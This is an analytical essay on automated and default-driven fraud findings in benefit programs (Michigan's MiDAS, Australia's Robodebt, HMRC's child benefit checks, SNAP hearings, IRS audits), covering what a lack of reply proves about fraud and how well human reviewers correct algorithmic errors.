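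Under a right to contest, software can make the first decision, and the claimant can then add facts that the form left out and demand an explanation. This may be enough for a disputed payment, especially if the agency collects nothing in the meantime. For fraud it has a serious weakness, because the accused person has to act to make the agency examine its evidence, although the accuser normally has the burden of proof. The IRS handles negligence penalties in much the same way. A taxpayer gets human review only by challenging the penalty, so someone who never received the letter gets none.

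An agency could let people contest an accusation and still require a human to decide uncontested cases, as Iowa does at its food-aid hearings. If the accused person does not attend, the officer hears only the agency's side, but the agency still has to prove that the accused lied.

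## The case for changing the default instead of adding a reviewer

A reviewer can overturn a finding only if the rules allow a different result. Suppose an agency treats every unanswered questionnaire as fraud, records 1,000 people as not answering, and hires staff to check the findings. The staff cancel 20 findings because those people did reply and the post room lost their answers. They confirm the other 980 because those people did not reply in time. If the agency changed the rule so that silence proved nothing about fraud, it could keep only the findings it could support with other evidence.

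The Michigan examiners who followed the logic trees and the Australian officers who averaged incomes by hand were in much the same position as these reviewers. On this view, an agency should settle what happens when nobody replies and what counts as proof of fraud before it decides where to put its staff.

### Green's objections to human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes a broader case against relying on reviewers. It examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that staff must be free to use their own judgment, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

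Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve whatever the software produces. A right to request human review afterwards helps only those who know about it and can use it. Even staff with real discretion often accept the software's bad advice and reject its good advice, according to the experiments and court data he cites. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

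That difficulty is smaller for a default finding of fraud. An examiner can see that a file contains a missed deadline and no evidence of intent without being better than MiDAS at prediction. A Michigan examiner with the authority to reject such a finding could have done so in minutes, so the rule was more of an obstacle than the examiner's judgment.

Green also objects that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed tool look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green answers that if the score cannot change any sentence, there is no reason to use it. If the score can change a sentence, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair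 enough to do so. Green also argues that a judge's discretion does not make the score more accurate.

Green would instead make an agency justify a tool in writing before using it. The more a decision depends on individual circumstances, the less he would leave to software. Where a decision needs a lot of judgment and the software is untrustworthy, he wants people alone to decide. Michigan's fraud findings are decisions of this kind, so his criticism of reviewers does not support letting software make them by itself.

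If the agency wants staff and software to work together, it would have to test whether the combination works, first with lay volunteers in a laboratory and then with practitioners. None of the policies Green examined required such a test. The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it before the agency could use the tool.

### Who takes the blame

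Human oversight can also shift responsibility for a system's errors onto the people using it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators. Green points out that the chief himself had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives that name to people in the investigators' position, who have little control over a system but take the blame when it fails. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

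One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, and the indirect reading was wrong. The operators concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Elish accepts that this made the accident worse. But managers had neglected a recurring fault in the pipes, and designers had built a control room that made it hard to see what was happening. A presidential commission described these wider causes, yet wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

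The contractors in the Michigan lawsuit used a similar defense when they attributed most of the decisions to agency examiners. Adding a reviewer's signature to every finding without changing the logic trees would have made that defense easier. The comparison is imperfect because newspapers are unlikely to blame an anonymous benefits examiner the way they blamed the plant's operators. A signature on each file is more likely to draw attention away from whoever wrote the rule.

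### Forms and deadlines as policy choices

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study public administration, treat such rules as policy in their own right. In *Administrative Burden*, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) divide the burden of dealing with the state into learning, compliance and psychological costs. For Nora Beck, the learning costs would be finding the letter and working out what the agency suspected. The compliance costs would be getting into her account and tracking down her payslips, and the psychological cost would be the strain of being under suspicion.

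Moynihan and colleagues call administrative burden a "venue of politics" because how it is split between the individual and the state is often a deliberate choice. Robodebt, for example, left claimants to find the payroll records that the department had once requested from employers.

Such choices attract little attention. Herd and Moynihan, in a book also called *Administrative Burden*, write that who should qualify for a benefit is debated publicly, while outsiders rarely notice details that administrators control, such as the length of a form. Michigan's agency made such a choice when it deleted the warning that silence would lead to a fraud finding, which left claimants to decide whether to reply without being told what would happen if they didn't.

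The burden is also unequal. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, argue that administrative burdens are both a source and a consequence of inequality. When not responding counts as fraud, a claimant who moves every few months can face a much higher risk of being judged fraudulent than an equally honest claimant with a settled address.

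This research is mostly about people who fail to get benefits they need, and it does not imply that agencies should abolish deadlines. Herd and Moynihan want to reduce burdens only as far as other public values allow, including cost and "program integrity". But the research does undermine the idea that harsh defaults are an unavoidable part of administration. Agencies can reduce burdens when they try. *Reducing Administrative Burdens* (2025), a guide for US states, reports that the Department of Homeland Security cut the time the public spends on its procedures by 21 million hours.

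### What silence could lead to instead

An agency has several milder options when someone doesn't reply:

| Default after silence | What the agency does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Second contact | Tries another address, telephones, or asks the employer | Takes staff time and may still fail |
| Pause | Suspends payment until the person answers | Hurts eligible people and does nothing about past payments |
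| Recovery without a fraud label | Reclaims an overpayment as a debt, with no penalty for lying | Produces false debts if the overpayment is unproven |

For Beck, a second contact would be the best of these, because one call to her employer would establish when she earned the money. A pause would have no effect if her benefits had already ended, as Patti Jo Cahoo's had ten months before Michigan opened her fraud case. Recovering the money without a fraud finding would be fair if Beck forgot to report a $180 shift, but unfair if she owes nothing. The agency would still need to prove the debt even if it dropped the fraud accusation, since Robodebt's false debts did not depend on a finding of fraud.

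SNAP, the American food aid program, combines some of these options. *Certification of Eligible Households*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, usually requires a state to write to a household when it receives information seriously at odds with the household's file. The letter must explain what the household has to provide, allow at least ten days for a reply and state what happens if the household doesn't reply. In that case, the state can end the household's benefits, or suspend them for a month first. A household that replies satisfactorily during that month gets its benefits back without reapplying, including those for the month it missed.

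Failing to report a change does not amount to fraud. The state can reclaim the resulting overpayment, but it cannot disqualify the recipient for that failure without going through the separate fraud procedure. If the state suspects fraud but decides not to pursue it, it must collect the overpayment as an "inadvertent household error".

### A hearing without the accused

The separate procedure can lead to a finding of an "intentional Program violation", the food-aid equivalent of a fraud determination. The person loses benefits for 12 months the first time, 24 months the second and permanently the third. The state must prove its case before a hearing officer or a court unless she signs a waiver of her right to a hearing.

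The state must give her at least 30 days' notice of a hearing. The notice states the charge, summarizes the evidence, tells her where she can examine it and warns that the officer will hear only the state's side if she does not attend. At the hearing she may refuse to answer questions. If she is absent, the officer must still find clear and convincing evidence, as in Iowa, both that she committed the violation and that she intended to. The officer must give reasons and identify the evidence behind them, and the state cannot disqualify her in the meantime.

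A Connecticut case shows the rule in practice. The state accused a man of hiding wages and wanted $1,370 back. He accepted delivery of the notice but did not attend the hearing, and the investigator brought no record of his wages. The hearing officer found him not guilty in the Connecticut Department of Social Services' *Notice of Decision* (2019). Under Michigan's rule, his silence would have been enough to convict him. The officer also barred the state from recovering the $1,370 because it had not proved a false statement or concealment. That reasoning conflates fraud with debt, although without wage records the state had not shown an overpayment either.

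A weakness of the procedure is that the state can hold the hearing even if the post office returns the notice as undeliverable. The state once had to prove that the accused had received the notice, but the federal government dropped this requirement to make hearings easier to hold (Federal Register, 1995). Ohio is more careful when a certified letter goes unclaimed. The Ohio Department of Job and Family Services' *Administrative Disqualification Hearings* allows the hearing to go ahead if the copy sent by ordinary post has not come back.

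Someone who missed the hearing because she never received the notice has 30 days from the written decision to say so, and can get a new hearing if the officer accepts her explanation. If she missed it for another reason, she has ten days from the hearing date. After a state-level hearing, she can appeal only in court. A person who signs a waiver is disqualified even if she ticks a box denying the facts. Someone other than her usual caseworker must review the evidence before the state offers her the waiver.

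A West Virginia woman ticked that box in January 2024 and wrote that she was signing "under duress". To its credit, the agency asked for a hearing instead of relying on her signature, but she did not attend. It accused her of leaving her husband and his income off her forms, and its evidence included his driving license, postal records and an address from his employer. In the West Virginia Office of Inspector General's *Decision of State Hearing Officer* (2024), the officer found the evidence clear and convincing, and noted that the woman "could not dispute facts" because she was absent. She must have known if her husband lived with her, but a husband who has moved out may leave his old address on official records for years, and the decision does not consider that possibility. How much the high standard of proof protected her depended on how hard the officer looked for an innocent explanation.

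### Whether milder defaults reward silence

Critics of a milder default can object that it rewards people for ignoring letters. Suppose a claimant lies to obtain $2,000 and the agency discovers half of such lies. If she ignores its letters and has to repay the $2,000 at most, lying gains her $1,000 on average. If she must also pay a $2,000 penalty when caught, her average gain falls to zero.

The food-aid rule answers much of this objection because a dishonest person cannot avoid the penalty by missing the hearing. Connecticut Department of Social Services (2020) found a man guilty in his absence of claiming benefits in Connecticut while already receiving them in Virginia. He had given the same false information in writing and in an interview, and someone else was using his Virginia card, which required his PIN. In a State of Alaska case, a woman who missed her hearing had started a job four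 days before she completed a form that omitted the job, and the officer inferred that she could hardly have forgotten it. In both cases, the evidence of intent came from the person's actions before the hearing.

The Connecticut case also shows why an agency should keep checking even when the accused seems guilty. The investigator first calculated the overpayment as $696, using an incorrect date supplied by Virginia. The correct figure was $521.

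The objection still has some force where investigators are scarce. An agency that can hold only a few hearings will settle for repayment in most cases, and some people who lied will only have to return the money they took. Food-aid law has a harsher rule for officials. In appeals between the federal Food and Nutrition Service and a state agency, a side that fails to appear without cause admits the other's allegations, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. That rule is easier to justify for a government body with lawyers and a permanent address than for a claimant who may have moved.

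### Whether institutional review would do better

Reviewing the rule could be as much a formality as reviewing each case. An agency that wants a system has a strong incentive to write a favorable report about it. Warnings from government lawyers did not stop Robodebt, and Stephen Geskey's objections did not change Michigan's logic trees.

Green's proposal differs in that someone outside the agency could refuse permission. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any new surveillance technology, discuss it at a public meeting and obtain the city council's approval. For state and federal agencies, he suggests that they invite public comments and be required to respond, as they already do when they make regulations. Benefit claimants may not have the time or technical knowledge to comment, and Green concedes that strong public participation "remains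 an open challenge".

The scope of the review matters too. Michigan's rule of treating silence as fraud predated MiDAS, so a review of only the new software might have approved the code and left the rule in place. Testing would be harder to turn into a paperwork exercise than a review. Before adopting a procedure, an agency could give its examiners invented files with a mismatch, a missed deadline and no evidence of intent, and count how many they mark as fraud.

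## What silence and data mismatches show about fraud

Michigan's rule treated an unanswered letter as proof of a lie. The weaker claim that silence is some evidence of fraud is easier to defend, because people who have cheated may be less willing to reply than people who have not. The strength of that evidence depends on how often each group fails to reply.

### How far silence moves the odds

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 5% chance of fraud means odds of 5 to 95. To take account of silence, multiply the odds by a ratio:

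odds after silence = odds before × (non-response rate of the guilty ÷ non-response rate of the innocent)

Suppose that 70% of people who committed fraud ignore a letter, and so do 20% of innocent people. These rates are invented. The ratio is 3.5, and for every 1,000 letters the results are as follows:

| | If 5% committed fraud | If 38% committed fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people who do not reply | 35 of 50 | 266 of 380 |
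| Innocent people who do not reply | 190 of 950 | 124 of 620 |
| Share of silent people who are guilty | 16% | 68% |

Silence multiplies the odds of fraud by 3.5 in both columns. The results differ because the flag that prompted the letters was much more accurate in one case than in the other. When the flag is inaccurate, most people who don't reply are innocent.

If 16% of the people who didn't reply had committed fraud, an agency that found fraud whenever someone failed to reply would be wrong more than five times in six. If the rate were 68%, the agency could argue that fraud was more likely than not, which is the British civil standard, but it would still wrongly accuse 124 of the 390 people who didn't reply.

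Even the 68% is a probability of fraud only if the agency started with the probability of fraud. Usually it knows, at best, how many flagged people turn out to be ineligible. Suppose that 38% are ineligible, that half of these lied and half forgot to report a change, and that 70% of each group ignore the letter. Then 133 of the 390 silent people, or 34%, lied. Silence here makes it more likely that a person is ineligible, but it doesn't help the agency tell whether an ineligible person lied or forgot.

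Like silence, a data mismatch changes the odds of fraud by the ratio of how often it occurs among guilty people to how often it occurs among innocent people. If the agency creates mismatches by averaging wages, as Robodebt did, more innocent people have one and the ratio falls. An agency also can't simply multiply the ratio for a mismatch by the ratio for silence, because one event can cause both. A claimant who takes a job in another city may create a wage mismatch and miss the letter about it without doing anything wrong.

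### HMRC's search for families who had left the country

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between the first claim for a baby and the child's sixteenth birthday. It can therefore keep paying people who have moved abroad. To find them, HMRC began comparing its records with the Home Office's international travel data. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the UK's public spending watchdog, describes the results.

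The travel data came mainly from passenger details that airlines supply before departure, so it included people who booked a flight and then cancelled. The Home Office told HMRC not to rely on the data alone to decide where someone lived.

In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff checked payroll tax records for signs that these people were still working in the UK, and removed 527. Other checks removed 79. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, suspended their payments immediately and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

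HMRC judged 61% of these people ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments and that the full scheme would save £14 for every £1 it cost. The government usually expects a saving of at least £3 for every £1.

### The 2025 rollout

Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened another 23,794 enquiries and again suspended payments immediately, this time without first checking payroll records. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not yet available, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) said the reason was "to streamline the process at an operational level".

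HMRC also replaced the letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which includes the EU. The new letter ran to 14 pages and had more than 70 questions, while travellers to other places received a six-page one. HMRC believes most people in the rollout got the longer letter but could not say how many. It had not tested the longer letter or asked its own customer service specialists to help design it.

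The Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of one. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

HMRC ended payments to claimants who did not reply within a month. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy for a short break and came home through Dublin. The UK does not check passports at the Irish land border, so HMRC wrote that "we have no record of your return". Simon Pilbrow lost his payments over a five-day holiday in Vienna two years earlier, although he had flown both ways through Heathrow. The Home Office would have missed that trip if it had still been searching only the previous year's records in 2025.

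Calls from claimants rose sharply in October. At the end of the month, HMRC stopped opening new enquiries, apologized, gave people four more weeks to reply and let them confirm by telephone that they were eligible. It also ran a simpler version of the payroll check on the open cases. In early November, HMRC was still "confident that the majority have been suspended correctly", according to a briefing reprinted in Revenuebenefits' *HMRC* (2025).

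Most of the claimants turned out to be eligible. By April 2026, HMRC had cleared 14,156 of the 23,794 (59%) and classed 9,010 (38%) as fraudulent or incorrect, according to the National Audit Office. The remaining cases were still open. In Northern Ireland, HMRC eventually confirmed that 744 of 826 people were eligible, its chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a September letter (Marks, 2026).

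HMRC cleared 5,327 of the 14,156 people through the payroll check, using records it already had. If HMRC had not restored the check, it would have ended payments to any of them who missed the deadline, because they had not supplied evidence that was in those records.

HMRC combines fraud with error, so the 38% is not a fraud rate. Most losses in child benefit arise because claimants have not told HMRC about a change in their circumstances. The 38% would include both a family that moved to Spain and forgot about the benefit and one that moved and deliberately kept the money. Neither is likely to open a letter sent to its old address in Leeds, so HMRC cannot tell from the lack of a reply which one committed fraud.

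### Staff decisions with a default result

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end eligibility. Staff suspended each payment manually, following guidance, and could allow for circumstances such as a request for more time. They also interpreted claimants' evidence before making a final decision.

People who replied got real human review, even if it came after the suspension. When someone did not reply, the employee had no new evidence to interpret and the procedure already specified the result, so an employee who ended the payments did much the same thing software would have done.

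HMRC therefore had a default outcome even though its decisions were not automatic. It had removed the payroll check, the one early step that required judgment, because its temporary staff were not experienced enough to perform it, but it still had those staff suspend thousands of payments. When HMRC restored the check, thousands of families got their money back without having to argue their case.

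### Where the people who never replied are counted

The National Audit Office does not report how many claimants never replied. HMRC classified every closed case as either eligible or ineligible, so the totals must include these claimants. Because HMRC's procedure was to end payments when someone did not reply, a claimant who never replied would count as ineligible unless the payroll check cleared them or HMRC later changed its decision.

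The monthly figures in the letter from Marks are consistent with this:

| Month | Eligible | Ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% | 20,800 |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 10,000 |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% | 5,700 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% | 500 |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% | 100 |

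Between December and February, HMRC closed about 9,500 cases and found roughly nine in ten of those people ineligible. Difficult cases may take longer, but the rate would also be high if eligible people replied quickly and HMRC closed the remaining cases when nobody answered.

In January, Marks told MPs that 5,600 cases were still open because the claimants had not responded to letters, phone calls or other contacts (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). HMRC treated them as having left the country. At that point it had judged only 1,109 people non-compliant. When an MP asked in February what had happened to the open cases, Tomlinson replied that HMRC was still checking its data.

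HMRC later found that its interim figures had included cases it never opened, so the 5,600 is only a rough guide. But if that many people never replied and HMRC classed them all as ineligible, they would make up about 60% of the 9,300 found ineligible. Among everyone else, the share found ineligible would be about 20%, not 39%.

In March, HMRC told the committee that its corrected data showed the exercise had been "more effective in removing error and fraud" than the interim figures suggested, according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The correction only slightly lowered the number of people found ineligible by December, from 1,109 to about 1,000. Almost all the increase came in the next two months, as HMRC closed the open cases.

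The same problem affects the pilot. HMRC ended the payments of people who did not reply, and all 3,656 enquiries were closed as either eligible or ineligible, so the 61% must include any non-responders whose payments stayed stopped. HMRC took the high rate as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments immediately, but its default for non-response had helped to produce that rate, and nobody outside HMRC can tell by how much.

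HMRC could reasonably argue that silence was stronger evidence here than in Michigan. A family living in the UK would notice that its payments had stopped and have good reason to call, and HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from people in the rollout. Patti Jo Cahoo was no longer claiming benefits when Michigan sent her questionnaire, so nothing prompted her to look for it. Many of the people who never answered HMRC had probably left the country. The rate also has errors in the other direction, because some ineligible people may have kept their benefit by confirming by phone that they still lived in the UK.

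HMRC could estimate what share of the people who never replied had moved abroad by tracing a random sample of a few hundred through their children's schools, their doctors or home visits. If nearly all of them had moved, the default outcome would be a good guide to residence, but it would still not show who had lied.

### Savings and compensation

HMRC put its gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million. It had expected £128 million in the first year and £366 million over five years. In September, Marks wrote that the long-term estimate would have to come down, and that HMRC was considering a longer search period to make up some of the loss.

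The £60 million figure is based on an estimate of about 9,500 ineligible claims, or roughly £6,300 each. Those claims would presumably include any from eligible families that never replied. Such a family with one child loses £27.05 a week, about £1,400 a year, and HMRC would record that money as a saving even though it should have paid it.

By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything. HMRC told the National Audit Office that complaints and compensation had both remained low, and offered this as evidence of how claimants had experienced the process. This again draws a conclusion from silence, since someone who has just spent weeks proving where she lives may not want to fill in another form for £63. HMRC had little other evidence, because its performance measures concentrated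 on ineligible claims and losses prevented, and it could not say how long eligible families had waited for their money.

### The 2026 redesign

HMRC started again in March 2026, at first with 50 new enquiries a week. It restored the payroll check at the beginning, added ferry and rail journeys to the travel data, and excluded people who had travelled from Northern Ireland to Ireland. It also removed cases in which the child had been born after the parent's absence, which the first rollout had sometimes included. The new form has at most 15 questions. Claimants have to send two kinds of evidence instead of four, and have been able to send it online since April.

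A claimant now has a month to reply before HMRC suspends her payments, and another month afterwards. If she answers neither letter, HMRC still ends her entitlement and calculates what she owes. This is a better way to handle silence than the original procedure, because the first letter gives eligible families a chance to reply without losing any money, and the suspension alerts those who missed it before HMRC makes a final decision.

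By late July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the people in the closed cases were ineligible. It is too early to compare this favorably with the 39% in the first rollout, as Marks does, because most of the new cases are still open. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases fell to 8% before rising to 41%.

### Tax credit audits by post

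The best figures on how many people fail to reply come from American tax audits. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) covers about 510,000 audits that the IRS conducted by post, all of tax returns from 2008 to 2015 that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit and that the IRS considered risky. The IRS held back the taxpayers' refunds and asked them to prove, for example, that a child lived with them. It gave them 30 days to reply, then sent further notices over about six months to those who did not.

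In about 11% of the audits, the letter was not delivered, and in another 42% to 43%, the person did not reply. The IRS disallowed the whole credit in both situations. It allowed the credit in full in only 8% to 9% of audits. By these figures, nearly three-fifths of all full disallowances involved someone who had sent no evidence. An official could truthfully report that the IRS refused the credit in more than 90% of the audits, but most of those audits involved people who had never replied.

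The taxpayers who did not reply had a strong incentive to do so, since the average credit was about $3,500 for wage earners and $4,200 for the self-employed. Their silence makes it plausible that many knew they were not entitled to the credit. It also weakens the argument that anyone with a good claim will respond once the money stops. Guyton and colleagues presume that some of these taxpayers were eligible but could not estimate how many, and they generally could not distinguish fraud from confusion in their data.

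A drop in claims after an audit doesn't establish that the people who stopped claiming had been cheating, either. The researchers compared audited taxpayers with unaudited taxpayers who had similar risk scores, using some near-random variation in whom the IRS selected. About 65% of the unaudited group claimed the credit the next year, and the audits reduced claiming by about 30 percentage points. But in a simpler comparison by audit outcome, claims fell by 28 to 31 points even among people whose letters never arrived, and by 7 to 9 points among those who had proved their claims.

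Undelivered mail also makes silence weaker evidence of guilt. Suppose that in the earlier example 11% of letters never arrive, whether the recipient is guilty or innocent, and that the 70% and 20% rates apply only to letters that do. The overall non-response rates become 73% and 29%, and the ratio falls from 3.5 to about 2.5. For someone who started with a 38% chance of guilt, silence raises it to 61%, not 68%. If the agency knows a letter was returned undelivered, it should draw no conclusion from the lack of a reply.

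People can receive a letter without understanding it. The National Taxpayer Advocate's blog post *EITC Audits Will Once Again Begin* gives non-response rates of 36% to 43% for low-income taxpayers in 2018 to 2021. It also cites a 2007 study in which more than a quarter of taxpayers did not realize from the notice that the IRS was auditing them.

### Deadlines for renewing food aid

The audit figures show how many people do not reply, but not how many would have replied under an easier procedure. Homonoff and Somerville (2020), in *Program Recertification Costs*, come closer to estimating this with a natural experiment in San Francisco. They analyzed about 40,000 renewals of SNAP food aid between November 2014 and November 2016. To renew, a household had to send in a form and proof of income and complete an interview by the end of the month. Caseworkers spread the first interview appointments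 across the month in order of case number, so each household's date was effectively random.

Households could reschedule a missed interview, but only within the same month. A household with an early appointment had more than four weeks to make it up, while one with a late appointment might have a few days. Households with appointments at the end of the month were 11 percentage points (22%) less likely to renew than those with appointments at the start.

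An appointment date cannot change whether a household is eligible or honest. In the published version of the study, Homonoff and Somerville point out that the date would have made no difference if everyone who failed to renew had been ineligible. They also found that households that lost benefits because of a late date were as needy as the average participant.

The researchers think the main problem was that people did not know about the interview or had forgotten it. Households with late dates were no less likely to complete the first interview they attempted, but they had less time to recover if they missed it. Voicemails and text messages seemed to reduce the damage. About three-quarters of the households that failed because of a late date soon returned to the program, while the rest stayed off it for at least a year. On average, a late date cost those households almost $600 in benefits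 over the year.

None of these households faced an accusation of fraud, and people might take an accusation more seriously than a renewal notice. Even so, an agency could make silence weaker evidence of guilt by setting a tight deadline. If the deadline raised the innocent non-response rate in the earlier example by the same 11 points, from 20% to 31%, and did not affect the guilty, silence would increase a 38% chance of guilt to 58%, not 68%.

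Some groups are also more likely to miss renewals. *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025), a review of research on the program, reports that employed adults, younger adults and households with children are more likely to lose food aid and then return to it. Employed people's wages can also produce a mismatch with an employer's records, so the people most exposed to a wage flag may be unusually likely to miss the letter about it. Homonoff suggested to the American Economic Association that agencies could keep paying benefits for a month after a missed deadline, or give everyone 30 days after the interview date to finish the paperwork.

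## How often human reviewers correct wrong findings

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually had people re-examine the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015, when MiDAS could find fraud without an employee deciding the case. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed.

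| How the agency first handled the case | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software decided it | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software opened it and referred it to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The combined rate of 70% follows from the other two rates, since 85% of the first group and 44% of the second add up to about 44,100 cases. The exact number was 43,928, according to *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), an article on the website of SBAM, a business association.

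The agency later reversed more than two in five of the findings that investigators had handled, although sending a case to an investigator appears, at first sight, to have halved the share of wrong findings.

### Why some reports say 93%

The agency had published a higher figure eight months earlier. In a first round of re-examination with the U.S. Department of Labor, it reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings made by the software, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Those cases are probably among the 40,195 in the final count, in which case the agency reversed about 74% of the other 17,800. The 93% covers only one batch of automatic decisions, whereas the 70% covers everything the agency re-examined.

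The number of cases in each group also changed. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) put "more than 20,000" cases in the automatic group and about 28,000 in a group with "some level of staff involvement". By August, the automatic group had almost doubled and the other had shrunk to 22,589 cases, which the agency now described as referred to an investigator. The agency did not explain the change. A looser definition of staff involvement in May could explain some of it, since that definition might have counted cases like Patti Jo Cahoo's, in which an employee merely opened the file.

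### What the investigators added

The agency did not send cases to investigators at random. It may have referred those with more evidence, such as cases in which the claimant had replied, and these could have been sounder from the start.

The figures also leave out everyone an investigator cleared, because the agency re-examined only cases that had ended in a penalty. Suppose investigators received 1,000 cases as weak as the ones the software decided, so that 850 were not fraud. If they cleared 732 of those and confirmed the other 118 along with the 150 real frauds, 44% of their 268 fraud findings would be wrong. But if only 44% of the cases they received were not fraud, confirming every case would produce the same error rate. The published 44% is therefore consistent with investigators catching 86% of the mistakes or none of them.

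The investigators followed the same logic trees as the software, so their results are weak evidence of what they would have decided using their own judgment. By May 2017, the agency had reversed 6,872 findings that involved staff. It attributed 15% of these reversals to new information from the claimant and 72% to its practice of averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. The U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed that practice, so most of the reversals came from a rule change rather than a closer review of the file.

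Finally, the agency was reviewing its own earlier decisions. It had an interest in defending them, but by 2017 Congress was also pressing it to clear people. It reversed the averaging cases unless an employer supplied weekly wages, which employers were often reluctant to do. It was right to reverse accusations without proof, though some of the people it cleared may have lied.

The agency's staff could reject findings in bulk when they had a reason to look again. In 2015 the agency withdrew about 8,500 disputed cases from the appeal system and returned them to its employees. The employees confirmed fraud in 582 (8%) of the first 7,328 cases they re-examined, according to FOX 17 (2015), a local television station. These claimants had all contested their findings, so their cases may have been unusually strong.

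In most of the reversals in the final review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency found that people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. A reviewer who checked only whether the overpayment was real, and not what the claimant knew, would have confirmed the original fraud findings.

### How readily people follow bad advice

Experiments avoid most of the problems with Michigan's figures, because the researcher knows which answers are wrong and can randomly assign what each participant sees. The experiments do not show that people accept every answer a machine gives.

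Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in public sector decisions. In their first experiment, participants judged a teacher using a prediction of the teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. The researchers found no automation bias in this experiment or in a second one. In the second, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a person.

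Dutch police officers behaved similarly with a mock crime-prediction system. *‘Just like I thought’* found that they followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment, and that explaining the recommendations did not affect the officers' trust in them. Such reviewers can correct mistakes that surprise them but are unlikely to catch mistakes they would have made themselves. This suggests that the staff's attitudes matter a good deal. Michigan's examiners, whom auditors had criticized as too hesitant to accuse anyone, might have been good at rejecting weak fraud findings if the logic trees had let them.

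*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people rejected good advice from an algorithm more often than they accepted bad advice. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. These rates appear to be shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. If so, the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted would be higher.

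### Mistakes that are too harsh

A wrong fraud finding is too harsh, and some evidence suggests that reviewers leave harsh mistakes uncorrected more often than lenient ones. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check the mark on a student's exercise. The mark was always 5 out of 10, but the exercise deserved 8 for half the teachers and 2 for the other half. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so working out the fair mark took no special skill. The researchers also randomly varied whether the 5 came from a colleague or an AI grader.

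When the mark was too low and attributed to a colleague, the teachers' own marks differed from the fair mark by 1.39 points on average, which removed more than half of the original three-point error. When the same mark was attributed to AI, their marks were off by 1.59 points. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the two groups was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too high, the label made no detectable difference. Teachers who thought the AI grader was competent were more inclined to leave its low mark unchanged.

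The effect is modest, and most of the remaining error had nothing to do with AI, since teachers also left part of a colleague's mistake uncorrected. They could all see that 5 was wrong but still gave it some weight. An examiner who inherits a finding of fraud may do the same, whether a person or an automated system made it.

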